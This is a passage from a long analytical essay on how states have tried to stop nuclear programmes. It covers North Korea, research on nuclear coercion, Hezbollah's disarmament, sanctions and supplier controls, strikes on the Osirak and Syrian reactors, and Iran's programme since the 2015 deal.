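North Korea accepted full inspections only in 1992. According to Peh and Park, what the IAEA found between May 1992 and February 1993 contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea said it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had about 90 grams. Chemical traces in its laboratories showed that it had done so three times between 1989 and 1991, and IAEA officials estimated that it had 7 to 14 kilograms. When the IAEA asked to see two waste sites that could have settled the matter, North Korea refused.

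In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. Peh and Park think it wanted to create a crisis that would bring the United States into direct talks. They quote the historian Sergey Radchenko, who judged that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, wanted to sell his compliance "at as high a price as possible". The United States agreed to talk, and in June North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

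The talks stalled, and the inspectors left in March 1994. That month a North Korean negotiator said that Seoul would become a "sea of fire" if war broke out. Seoul is about 40 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery. In May North Korea began removing fuel that held enough plutonium for about five bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. Washington prepared to seek UN sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war. Strong sanctions were doubtful in any case because China could veto them.

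The Pentagon also drew up a plan to bomb Yongbyon. William Perry, then defence secretary, later wrote that the attack could have destroyed the reactor without spreading radiation, but would probably have started a war. According to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, President Bill Clinton received estimates in May that the first 90 days of a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers, besides a vast number of civilians. The American commander in Korea thought that a full war could kill a million people. In the inequality, p and V were high and c was modest, so the decision depended on q and H.

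The United States had no easy way to reduce the risks of a strike on North Korea's nuclear programme. Destroying North Korea's artillery first would have meant starting the war. Sending reinforcements might have convinced the North that an attack was coming and led it to strike first. Clinton's advisers were discussing reinforcements on 16 June 1994 when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il-sung would freeze the programme. South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, later said that he had argued against a strike. His country, which stood to gain the most from ending the programme, also had the most to lose from an attempt to end it by force.

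### The Agreed Framework and the bomb

The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994.

| North Korea would | The United States would |
|---|---|
| Freeze its working reactor, two larger ones under construction and its plutonium plant | Arrange for two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003 |
| Stay in the NPT and let the IAEA monitor the freeze | Arrange for 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished |
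| Accept full inspections before key parts of the new reactors arrived | Give assurances against nuclear attack and ease trade restrictions |
| Dismantle the frozen plants once the new reactors were complete | Move towards diplomatic relations |

The freeze was valuable. One of the unfinished reactors could have made 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads, and North Korea never completed it. But the agreement postponed the question of how much plutonium North Korea already had. It also confined IAEA inspectors almost entirely to the frozen plants, and North Korea began work on enriching uranium at sites they had no right to search.

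Both sides fell behind on their promises. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress weeks after the signing, oil deliveries often came late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002. That October, American officials confronted North Korea over the enrichment programme. Oil deliveries stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT at once, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993. It tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but no country attacked North Korea.

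Peh and Park conclude that the NPT worked in this case because its purpose was to expose the violation, and it did. That gives the inspectors fair credit. But the case also supports Iklé's warning, because nobody who saw the evidence could find a response that was both strong enough and safe enough.

Attacking became harder each time the United States considered it.

| Year | State of the programme | What stood in the way |
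|---|---|---|
| 1994 | One working reactor at a known site | The threat to Seoul, and then the offer of a freeze |
| 2003 | Plutonium moved, enrichment sites unknown | Force could no longer end the programme, and the United States was at war in Iraq |
| 2006 | A long-range missile on its launch pad, and a bomb test three months later | Perry and a colleague publicly urged a strike on the missile, but the government preferred diplomacy |
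| 2017 | Six tests, and missiles that could probably reach the United States | North Korea could retaliate with nuclear weapons against South Korea, Japan and perhaps American cities |

The threat to Seoul was only part of the reason Washington did not attack North Korea in 1994. A deal was also available, which made war look worse by comparison. But without the artillery threat, Washington might have bombed Yongbyon while the nuclear programme was still in one place. The artillery protected North Korea for long enough to get a stronger deterrent.

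In 2025 the Stockholm research institute SIPRI estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads. The country wrote its nuclear status into its constitution in 2023 and signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia in 2024. In November 2026 its leader, Kim Jong Un, ignored an offer from Donald Trump to meet during Trump's visit to Asia. Days later Kim toured nuclear plants and called for more weapons, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). He also said he would treat any attempt to deny the country's nuclear status as an open declaration of war, as Focus reported in *Кім Чен Ин заговорив про оголошення війни* (2026). North Korea had also threatened war over sanctions in 1994.

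Kim told foreign ambassadors that his country sought security and "neither pursues supremacy nor expansion", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Kim says North Korea seeks security, not supremacy* (2026). His order that the army find more uses for short-range nuclear weapons is harder to reconcile with that claim, although he justified it by citing the danger from South Korea and the United States.

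### Do nuclear weapons help the enforcer too?

Most of the leading enforcers also have nuclear weapons, which might make a holdout more likely to give way. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's (2017) book on nuclear coercion, tests whether nuclear weapons help states make others comply, using 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change from another and threatened force. Some threats came from several states at once, so the cases give 242 pairs of challenger and target, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. A threat counted as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force.

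| Success rate of threats | Challenger with the nuclear advantage | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed challengers against all others | 20% | 32% |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons, against all other cases | 16% | 33% |
| Nuclear-armed against other challengers, other factors held equal | 29% | 41% |

The gap in the last row could be due to chance, so it does not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but there is no sign that they help either. Counting warheads, comparing the sizes of the two arsenals, or defining success more loosely made no difference. Nuclear states' lower success rate does not seem to come from making harder demands, since only 51% of their demands concerned territory or who should govern, compared with 72% for other states.

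Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the result by arguing that nuclear weapons cannot achieve a challenger's aims, such as seizing territory intact or finding a hostage. Using them would also do the challenger enormous political damage, and its own survival is rarely at stake, so its threat to use them is hard to believe. A state defending its existence has much more reason to carry out such a threat. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, nuclear weapons protect a holdout much better than they help an enforcer. But their data cover only attempts to compel, so they do not test how well nuclear weapons deter.

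*Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020) includes three critiques of the book. Kyle Beardsley points out that failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none. States in difficult disputes may be more likely to build nuclear weapons, and states that have them may demand more, which would hide the benefit. He also questions the coding of the Cuban missile crisis as an American success, since the Soviet Union got American missiles removed from Turkey. Nina Tannenwald thinks the doubts about compellence largely apply to deterrence too. Dan Reiter suggests that nuclear threats might still work when the stakes are highest. An enforcer might see the stakes that way if a technology threatened its survival.

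The political scientist Matthew Kroenig used a different list of crises and reported the opposite result in Duck of Minerva, that states with a nuclear advantage won more often. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of the crises on that list contain no coercive threat, and that the list counts military victories as successes. For example, it counts the 1991 Gulf War as an American win although Iraq had rejected the American ultimatum.

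Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, criticise both sides for studying mostly non-nuclear threats. They find only ten real attempts at nuclear compellence since 1945, of which about three succeeded (against Japan in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1962 and China in 1969). They argue that nuclear threats work best when they come as a surprise, because a state that already knows about its opponent's arsenal has taken it into account before entering a crisis. A holdout that starts a weapons programme has usually taken its opponents' arsenals into account too.

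None of the nuclear states' threats that Sechser and Fuhrmann list included a demand that a country give up a nuclear programme. The closest are the demands that Iraq readmit inspectors, which worked in 1997 and failed in 1998. The study is therefore indirect evidence about arms control, but it suggests that an enforcer should not count on its nuclear weapons to make a holdout comply.

### Hezbollah and the Lebanese government

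An armed group can deter its own government much as a state deters a foreign enforcer. The Taif accord of 1989, which ended Lebanon's civil war, required all militias to disband and hand their weapons to the state. Hezbollah, an Iran-backed Shia party and militia, was the only group to refuse, according to Arab News' *US ambassador presses Hezbollah to disarm 'voluntarily'* (2026). The accord made no exception for Hezbollah, but the government long treated its weapons as a means of resisting Israeli occupation.

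In May 2008, Hezbollah showed that trying to disarm it could lead to deadly fighting. Lebanon's cabinet had tried to shut down the group's private telephone network, which Hezbollah considered part of its arsenal. Hezbollah's fighters and their allies took over much of west Beirut within days, and dozens of people died. The army, which had split along religious lines during the civil war, stayed out of the fighting. The cabinet reversed its decision, and a settlement later that month gave Hezbollah and its allies enough cabinet seats to block major decisions.

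Israel badly weakened Hezbollah in the 2024 war, which reduced the harm the group could threaten. In August 2025 the Lebanese government adopted a policy that only the state may hold weapons. The Lebanese army reported in January 2026 that it had largely carried out the first phase, south of the Litani river near the Israeli border. Fighting between Israel and Hezbollah broke out again in 2026, and the deals that followed created zones where only the Lebanese army could operate. By mid-November nobody had formally certified any of the first zones as free of Hezbollah's weapons (*A Little Headroom In Lebanon*, Eurasia Review, 2026).

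On 5 October 2026 the authorities stopped a truck carrying half a tonne of explosives towards Beirut. Hezbollah said the explosives were its own and were for use against Israeli troops. On 1 December the cabinet sent the case to the Judicial Council, a state security court that allows no appeal. Hezbollah's two ministers walked out, and its supporters blocked roads around the capital. A car struck and killed a soldier during the unrest. Hezbollah warned that the government was pushing Lebanon "to the brink of internal explosion" (Arab News, *Hezbollah warns of national unrest*, 2026). On the fourth day of protests, police detained 17 people they accused of throwing hand grenades. A senior Hezbollah official said the group "cannot be defeated or ended" (Houssari, *Hezbollah warns of 'surprises' as clashes with Lebanese army continue*, 2026).

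The government had not backed down by 4 December, and Hezbollah's main Shia ally, the parliamentary speaker Nabih Berri, had kept his ministers in the cabinet. But the army may be too weak for a confrontation. *Lebanon's Hezbollah Showdown Moves From the Cabinet to the Street* (Cruise, 2026) puts it at fewer than 80,000 people, who earn about 30% of what they did before the 2019 financial crisis. Analysts disagree about whether the army would obey an order to disarm Hezbollah by force.

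Israel can destroy weapons from the air and has far less to fear from Hezbollah than Lebanon's government does. But bombing cannot stop the group from rearming, and it gives Hezbollah an argument for staying armed. Israel says it will leave southern Lebanon only when Hezbollah disarms, and Hezbollah cites Israel's presence there as the reason it needs weapons. *Disarming Hezbollah Can Only Succeed as a Domestic Process* (Safieddine, 2026) argues that military means alone are unlikely to work. A domestic settlement would have to offer Hezbollah's supporters something in return for the group's weapons, so the government would again have to bargain.

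## What sanctions, pressure on allies and air strikes have achieved

Enforcers have ended or slowed several nuclear programmes without conquering the countries involved, by cutting off trade and aid, threatening to stop protecting an ally, blocking equipment sales and bombing reactors. These methods work only if the target depends on something the enforcer can take away, or keeps its programme where aircraft can destroy it.

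### Why sanctions look weaker than they are

American sanctions have a poor record against nuclear programmes that are already under way. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Nicholas Miller counted 22 cases, of which 3 succeeded. Miller considers this count a poor guide to what sanctions achieve, and Matthew Fuhrmann agrees in a discussion of the book, *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). A government that depends on American trade, aid or troops is unlikely to start a programme if it expects to lose them as a result, so the governments that face sanctions are mostly those that can bear them. Fuhrmann compares this *selection effect* to judging traffic laws by the number of speeding tickets, which leaves out everyone who slowed down.

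Suppose a bomb is worth 40 to each of two governments, and only one of them depends heavily on the enforcer.

| | Dependent state | Independent state |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if sanctions begin | 100 | 30 |
| Expected loss if the chance of sanctions is 20% | 20, so it starts a programme | 6, so it starts |
| Expected loss if the chance is 60% | 60, so it does not start | 18, so it starts |
| Response once sanctions begin | Stops, if it had started | Continues |

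From 1976, Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries trading in the most sensitive nuclear technology outside international inspection. To use illustrative figures, this was like raising the chance of sanctions from 20% to 60%. After that, sanctions mostly fell on states that depended little on the United States, and those states continued their nuclear programs. Sanctions could still change the mind of a government that had started its program before the laws made the threat believable, or one that had underestimated the harm sanctions would do. Miller puts South Korea and Taiwan in the first group. Iraq and, for a time, Iran are in the second, because many countries joined the sanctions against them.

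Nicholas Miller of Brown University measured each country's dependence on the United States by its trade, its economic and military aid, and the American troops it hosted. He found that dependent states became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after 1976, even after he accounted for membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By his count, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since, none of them firmly aligned with Washington.

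The main weakness of Miller's argument is that statistics can hardly separate the effects of three measures introduced close together. The NPT took effect in 1970, suppliers began coordinating their export rules in the mid-1970s, and the American laws followed almost at once. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was already in force, and that export rules would have held back America's adversaries as much as its friends. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, points out that he infers the power of the threat from what governments did, with little evidence of what they thought, and Miller accepts this. Dependent states also tend to have American protection, which gives them less reason to want a bomb.

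Sanctions may be becoming less effective. In *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (2024), Miller expects more states to learn to do without the dollar, and rivalry among the great powers to block joint sanctions in the Security Council. For sanctions to work, the target must also believe that they will end if it complies. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), he suggests giving Congress a say in each deal, so that the next administration is less likely to undo it, and using export credits so that the target benefits quickly.

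### Pakistan and India

Pakistan needed American aid, but from 1979 the United States also needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. The United States had cut off aid over Pakistan's nuclear work in 1977, and did so again in April 1979. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed the president to waive the sanctions, and the Reagan administration gave Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years. A later law required the president to certify every year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents did so until 1990, a year after the Soviet army left Afghanistan, and by then Pakistan could build a bomb.

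Miller does not think the waivers show that Washington lacked commitment to non-proliferation, because it was trying to win a war. The historian Jayita Sarkar answers that if geopolitics always comes first, the policy is selective in practice. Sarkar's point matters more to a government deciding whether to build nuclear weapons, because that government needs to know only whether the enforcer will punish it. Andrew Coe adds that offers of help could not work either, because Pakistan expected the help whether or not it stopped its program. Miller thinks a stronger formal alliance might have persuaded Pakistan to stop.

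India got similar treatment. A 1978 law barred nuclear exports to countries that kept some of their plants closed to inspectors, but President Jimmy Carter waived it to keep supplying fuel to an Indian power station. India and Pakistan both tested bombs in May 1998, and the United States imposed sanctions on both. It eased many of them within months and lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when it again wanted help in Afghanistan. In 2008, at Washington's request, the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their rules.

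### Taiwan and South Korea

In 1969 President Richard Nixon told America's Asian allies to do more for their own defence. He withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea in 1971 and visited Beijing the next year. As Miller recounts, South Korea responded by starting a secret nuclear weapons programme, and Taiwan sped up an existing one.

In 1975 South Korea agreed to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. American officials threatened to withhold finance for a power reactor, and South Korea gave up the purchase in January 1976. That May the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, warned his Korean counterpart that the United States would review the whole relationship, including military ties, if South Korea insisted on developing nuclear weapons. South Korea suspended the programme by the end of the year. It became interested again after President Carter announced in 1977 that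 he would withdraw American ground troops, a plan he shelved in 1979. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who took power after South Korea's president was murdered that year, shut down what remained of the programme. In 1981 Ronald Reagan received Chun at the White House and promised that the troops would stay.

Taiwan had a research reactor from Canada, similar to the one that made the plutonium for India's first test, and a small laboratory for separating plutonium. The United States supplied Taiwan's weapons and the fuel for its power stations. Under American pressure, Taiwan promised in 1976 not to separate plutonium, and it dismantled the laboratory soon afterwards. But it secretly resumed work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States. Washington then made the new president agree to end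 the work and close the reactor.

The United States got what it wanted from both Taiwan and South Korea, although in Taiwan it needed a spy and a second round of pressure. Macdonald suggests that Taiwan may have believed the earlier threats but carried on because it feared the United States would abandon it whatever it did, or because it thought it could keep the work hidden. South Korea also hid some work, admitting in 2004 that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000.

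Threatening to withdraw protection works only on an ally that needs it, as West Germany did in the 1960s. Suppose an ally values protection at 100 and a bomb at 40. It will give up the bomb to stay protected. If it comes to believe there is only a 30% chance that its protector would fight, the protection is worth 30, less than the bomb, and the threat fails. The bomb is probably worth more to the ally by then as well. The protector therefore loses influence just when the ally has most reason to build a bomb. Carter's plan to withdraw troops weakened American influence in Seoul in this way. France, by contrast, could afford its own weapons, and according to Coe it expected American benefits whether or not it stopped its weapons program.

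Civilian nuclear power can make a state more dependent. Miller has argued that power programmes make secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more damaging, since a country with reactors has more to lose. These effects offset some of the technical help that a power programme gives to bomb-makers. Taiwan, whose power stations needed American fuel, is a good example.

### What supplier controls delayed

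India made the plutonium for its 1974 test with a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for selling nuclear equipment. According to Miller, America's European allies exported enrichment or plutonium-separation technology to Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt before 1980. He finds no clear case of a European government approving such an export since then.

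The controls closed some routes to a bomb and left others open. France cancelled a plutonium plant for Pakistan in 1978 under American pressure. Pakistan relied on uranium instead. The engineer A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor, and his agents bought parts from European companies, often items too ordinary to be on any control list. Iraq bought much of its equipment in Europe in the 1980s. After inspectors discovered this in 1991, the Nuclear Suppliers Group extended its rules to equipment that also has non-nuclear uses. India struggled for decades to buy fuel and reactors for its power stations but continued to make plutonium for weapons.

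Sarkar argues that controls were weak in the 1970s and 1980s because many European governments and companies wanted the sales. Miller doubts that controls achieve much unless sanctions back them. Every delay also gives a state under controls time to train its own engineers, after which it needs suppliers less. The controls worked best against states that had to buy a whole plant. Governments now face a similar choice over what to restrict in the case of advanced computer chips.

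### Attacks on nuclear plants

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear plants of a state without nuclear weapons, and tested what made an attack more likely. States were more willing to attack when they expected the target to use the bomb or behave more aggressively once it had one. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

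A history of violent conflict between the two states was one of the strongest predictors. Other researchers recalculated the effect from the data behind Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) and got the same estimate of 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 4.8, so its direction is much clearer than its size. The recalculation confirms the arithmetic but does not test whether other reasonable methods would give the same answer.

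Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes the main attacks.

| Years | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Allied commandos and bombers attacked a plant in Norway that made heavy water for Germany | Bombing cost the plant a few months' production, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying its heavy water |
| 1980 | Iran bombed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad | Minor damage |
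| 1981 | Israel bombed Osirak | Destroyed |
| 1984–88 | Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr | Varying damage |
| 1991 | American aircraft bombed Iraqi nuclear sites | Heavy damage to some, but the Americans did not know about others |
| 1993 | The United States fired missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant | Set back one method of enrichment |
| 2007 | Israel bombed a Syrian reactor | Destroyed |

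Most of these attacks took place during wars. A state that is already bombing its enemy risks little extra by hitting a reactor too, which may be why fear of retaliation seemed to matter so little. Fuhrmann's accounts of attacks that were considered but never carried out suggest that such fear often does matter. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute, partly because officials feared condemnation abroad. The Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant in the 1970s, and Washington declined. A likely explanation is that states consider attacking because they are hostile to the target, then decide whether to go ahead based on the risks.

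Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) found in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that only two strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941 were in peacetime, both by Israel. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, partly because Iran had never fought a war with Israel. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025, but by then Israel and Iran had already exchanged missile fire.

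### Osirak and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor, which France had built, before Iraq could start it. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have made "three, four, five bombs".

Defenders of the raid argue that it removed Iraq's main route to plutonium and that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme again, which Fuhrmann and Kreps count as an indirect benefit of a strike. Saddam also seems to have wanted a bomb before the raid. The scholars Hal Brands and David Palkki found in captured Iraqi records that he was talking in the late 1970s about using one to neutralise Israel's nuclear weapons in a war.

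Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor forced Iraq onto a harder and slower route to a bomb but also prompted a secret weapons programme where none had existed. A decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb. According to *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* in The National Interest, she found that Iraq's earlier work had been drifting without consistent political support and that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons. French technicians and IAEA inspectors would also have been well placed to notice any misuse.

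Both sides accept that the raid destroyed the reactor and delayed Iraq's programme, but they disagree about what Saddam would have done without it. His ambitions in the 1970s make it unlikely that he would have let the programme drift forever. But Braut-Hegghammer has better evidence on what Iraq's scientists were doing, and she shows that serious weapons work began after the raid.

Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* notes that Israel's raid succeeded against the Iraqi reactor but may have failed to make Israel safer in the long run. Iraq's new programme was also much harder to detect. Harvard's Belfer Center warns that attacks can drive work underground and give the outside world a false sense of security, and in 1991 the United States did not know about much of what Iraq had built. Only Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War that year and the inspections that followed stopped the programme,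 and Saddam might well have got a bomb if he had not invaded Kuwait.

Israel's attack on Syria had a better outcome. In 2007 Israel discovered a reactor that North Korea was helping to build at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, and its prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush later wrote that the air force could have destroyed it easily, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning would create "severe blowback". American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less sure that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for separating plutonium. Israel destroyed the reactor on its own that September.

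After Israel bombed its reactor, Syria bulldozed the site and did not retaliate, and few governments condemned the raid. Israel's public silence helped, because it let Syria deny that it had lost a reactor. Syria had no obvious way to build another, because it had depended on North Korea for the first. Civil war broke out in 2011, so nobody knows whether Syria would have tried.

Iraq and Syria each had a programme that relied on one known building and on foreign help. Fuhrmann and Kreps thought Iran in 2012 had neither weakness, because it had its own engineers and many sites, perhaps including some secret ones.

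### Waiting until the bomb seems near

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models when an enforcer would attack a state that is working towards a bomb, given incomplete intelligence about the state's progress. It assumes that the two cannot make a deal, because the state could always break it in secret. In the model, the enforcer waits, since the programme may stall and war is costly, and attacks only when success seems near.

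A simplified version shows how sure the enforcer needs to be. Let b be the chance that the programme is in its final stage, and λ the chance that a final-stage programme produces a bomb within a year. Attacking costs C and ends the programme for good. Facing a nuclear-armed rival costs L, and δ is the discount factor, as before. Attacking now costs C, whereas waiting a year and then attacking costs bλL + (1 − bλ)δC. The enforcer should attack now if

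bλ > (1 − δ)C / (L − δC)

Suppose L is 100, λ is 0.2 and δ is 0.9.

| Cost of attacking | Attack if the chance that the programme is in its final stage exceeds | Chance of attacking too early, at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21% | 79% |
| 60 | 65% | 35% |

Even an enforcer that acts sensibly can therefore attack too early or wait too long. It may attack when a bomb is still years away, as the United States did in 2003 when it invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed. If the loss from an attack is 60 and the enforcer thinks there is a 60% chance that the programme is in its final stage, it should wait, but it then runs a 12% risk of a bomb within the year. When the loss from attacking is smaller, the enforcer is less likely to wait too long but more likely to attack in error.

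Better intelligence can encourage states to start a programme. Suppose an enforcer can't tell early programmes from those in their final stage, but knows that half are in the final stage and considers that enough to justify an attack. It should then attack every programme it finds, and a government that expects this may never start one. If the enforcer could tell the stages apart, it would leave early programmes alone, so a government could do the early work safely and would have to hide only the final stage. Sabotage can have the same effect if it convinces the enforcer that it has plenty of time.

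Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that Bas and Coe tested the model on 219 cases. In peacetime, enforcers attacked in about 6% of cases where they estimated that a bomb was less than four years away, and in 1.9% where they thought it was further off. They were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the bomb seemed near.

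The difference in actual attacks rests on few events, since 6% of all 219 cases would be only 13 attacks. The two Israeli raids also fit the model poorly. Fuhrmann notes that neither Iraq nor Syria was on the verge of a bomb. Israel struck when it did partly because bombing a reactor after it has started could spread radioactive material. An enforcer may therefore attack early because the target will soon be harder and less safe to bomb. The assumption that no deal is possible is also too strong, given how many governments have accepted payment or inspections instead of building weapons.

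| Tool | What the target must depend on or lack | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of sanctions | Must depend on the enforcer's trade or aid, and believe that sanctions will come if it builds and end if it stops | Dependent states never start a programme | The enforcer needs the target's help and waives the penalty, as with Pakistan |
| Threat to withdraw protection | Must need the protector and still trust it | South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes | The ally loses faith in the protector and builds its own bomb |
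| Supplier controls | Must lack the engineers and factories to make the equipment itself | France cancelled its sale of a plutonium plant to Pakistan | The target finds another route, as Pakistan did with centrifuges |
| Air strike | Must rely on a few known sites and lack the means to rebuild or retaliate | Syria did not rebuild its reactor | The target starts a larger secret programme, as Iraq did, or retaliates and starts a war |

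## Iran since 2015: the nuclear deal, the strikes and the closed strait

Since 2015, Iran's opponents have tried to limit its nuclear programme with payment, inspections, sanctions, air strikes and a naval blockade. Iran has bargained, built up nuclear material, refused inspectors and closed the Strait of Hormuz. Closing the strait did great harm to the world economy and did not require a nuclear weapon.

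### What the 2015 deal exchanged

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Most of the limits concerned enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that fuels reactors and bombs. That share is 0.7% in natural uranium, typically 3% to 5% in power-station fuel and about 90% in weapons.

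| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 20%, until an interim deal in 2014 | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg as a gas compound, or 203 kg of uranium | 15 years |
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | About 6,100 | 10 years |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | Enriching | No enrichment | 15 years |

Iran also redesigned a reactor that could have made plutonium and accepted closer inspections than the NPT requires. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

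In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the nuclear cuts the deal required. The UN and the European Union lifted their nuclear sanctions, and the United States stopped punishing foreign companies for most trade with Iran. Iran regained access to tens of billions of dollars held abroad, and its oil exports roughly doubled within two years.

Both sides could undo the deal. Iran had put its surplus centrifuges in storage instead of destroying them. The other governments could bring back UN sanctions through a procedure called snapback. If one of them complained of a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China could veto new sanctions on Iran, but not the return of the old ones. Snapback was available only until October 2025, when the resolution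 that set it up was due to lapse, ten years after the deal's adoption (text in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

### Withdrawal and build-up

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups it supported. Renewed American sanctions drove away most buyers of Iranian oil. Britain, France and Germany stayed in the deal but could not make up the loss, because their companies feared being shut out of the American market.

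Iran kept to the limits for another year and then broke them one at a time, so that no single step looked like a reason for war.

| Date | Step | IAEA estimate of uranium enriched to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Iran exceeds the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level | None |
| January 2021 | It resumes enriching to 20% | None |
| February 2021 | It stops the additional inspections | None |
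| April 2021 | It starts enriching to 60% | First small amounts |
| October 2024 | | 182 kg |
| February 2025 | | 275 kg |
| May 2025 | | 409 kg |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel attacks | 441 kg |

The jump after October 2024 was partly retaliation. When the IAEA's board censured Iran that November, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly output of 60% uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

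Talks on restoring the deal had already failed in 2022. Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw, which President Joe Biden had no power to give. Iran could respond to the American withdrawal because it had kept its centrifuges and engineers. Spaniel's model would predict that a state in this position would keep its ability to build weapons, and Iran learned from the withdrawal that it had been right to do so.

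The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's total stock of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kg, almost 49 times the deal's limit. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to 60% and contained about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb, so Iran had material for about ten bombs if it enriched further. Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work of enriching it to 90%.

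### The strikes of June 2025

The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection agreement on 12 June 2025. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have still not seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is. Iran and the United States had been due to hold another round of talks that weekend.

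On 22 June American aircraft and missiles hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the twelve days of fighting, but it gave advance warning of its one strike on an American base, in Qatar. Its strongest ally, Hezbollah, had lost much of its power in the previous year's war.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the three sites (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). Bombing also damaged the plant that converted uranium into the forms needed for enrichment and fuel, and Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists.

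It is harder to say what the strikes prevented. Two weeks earlier the IAEA had reported clear violations, including undeclared material and past work on weapons, but no evidence of a current secret programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. Israel argued that Iran had come too close to a bomb to wait. Both could be right, because Iran had almost all the enriched uranium it needed and might have been able to start a weapons project quickly even if none was under way.

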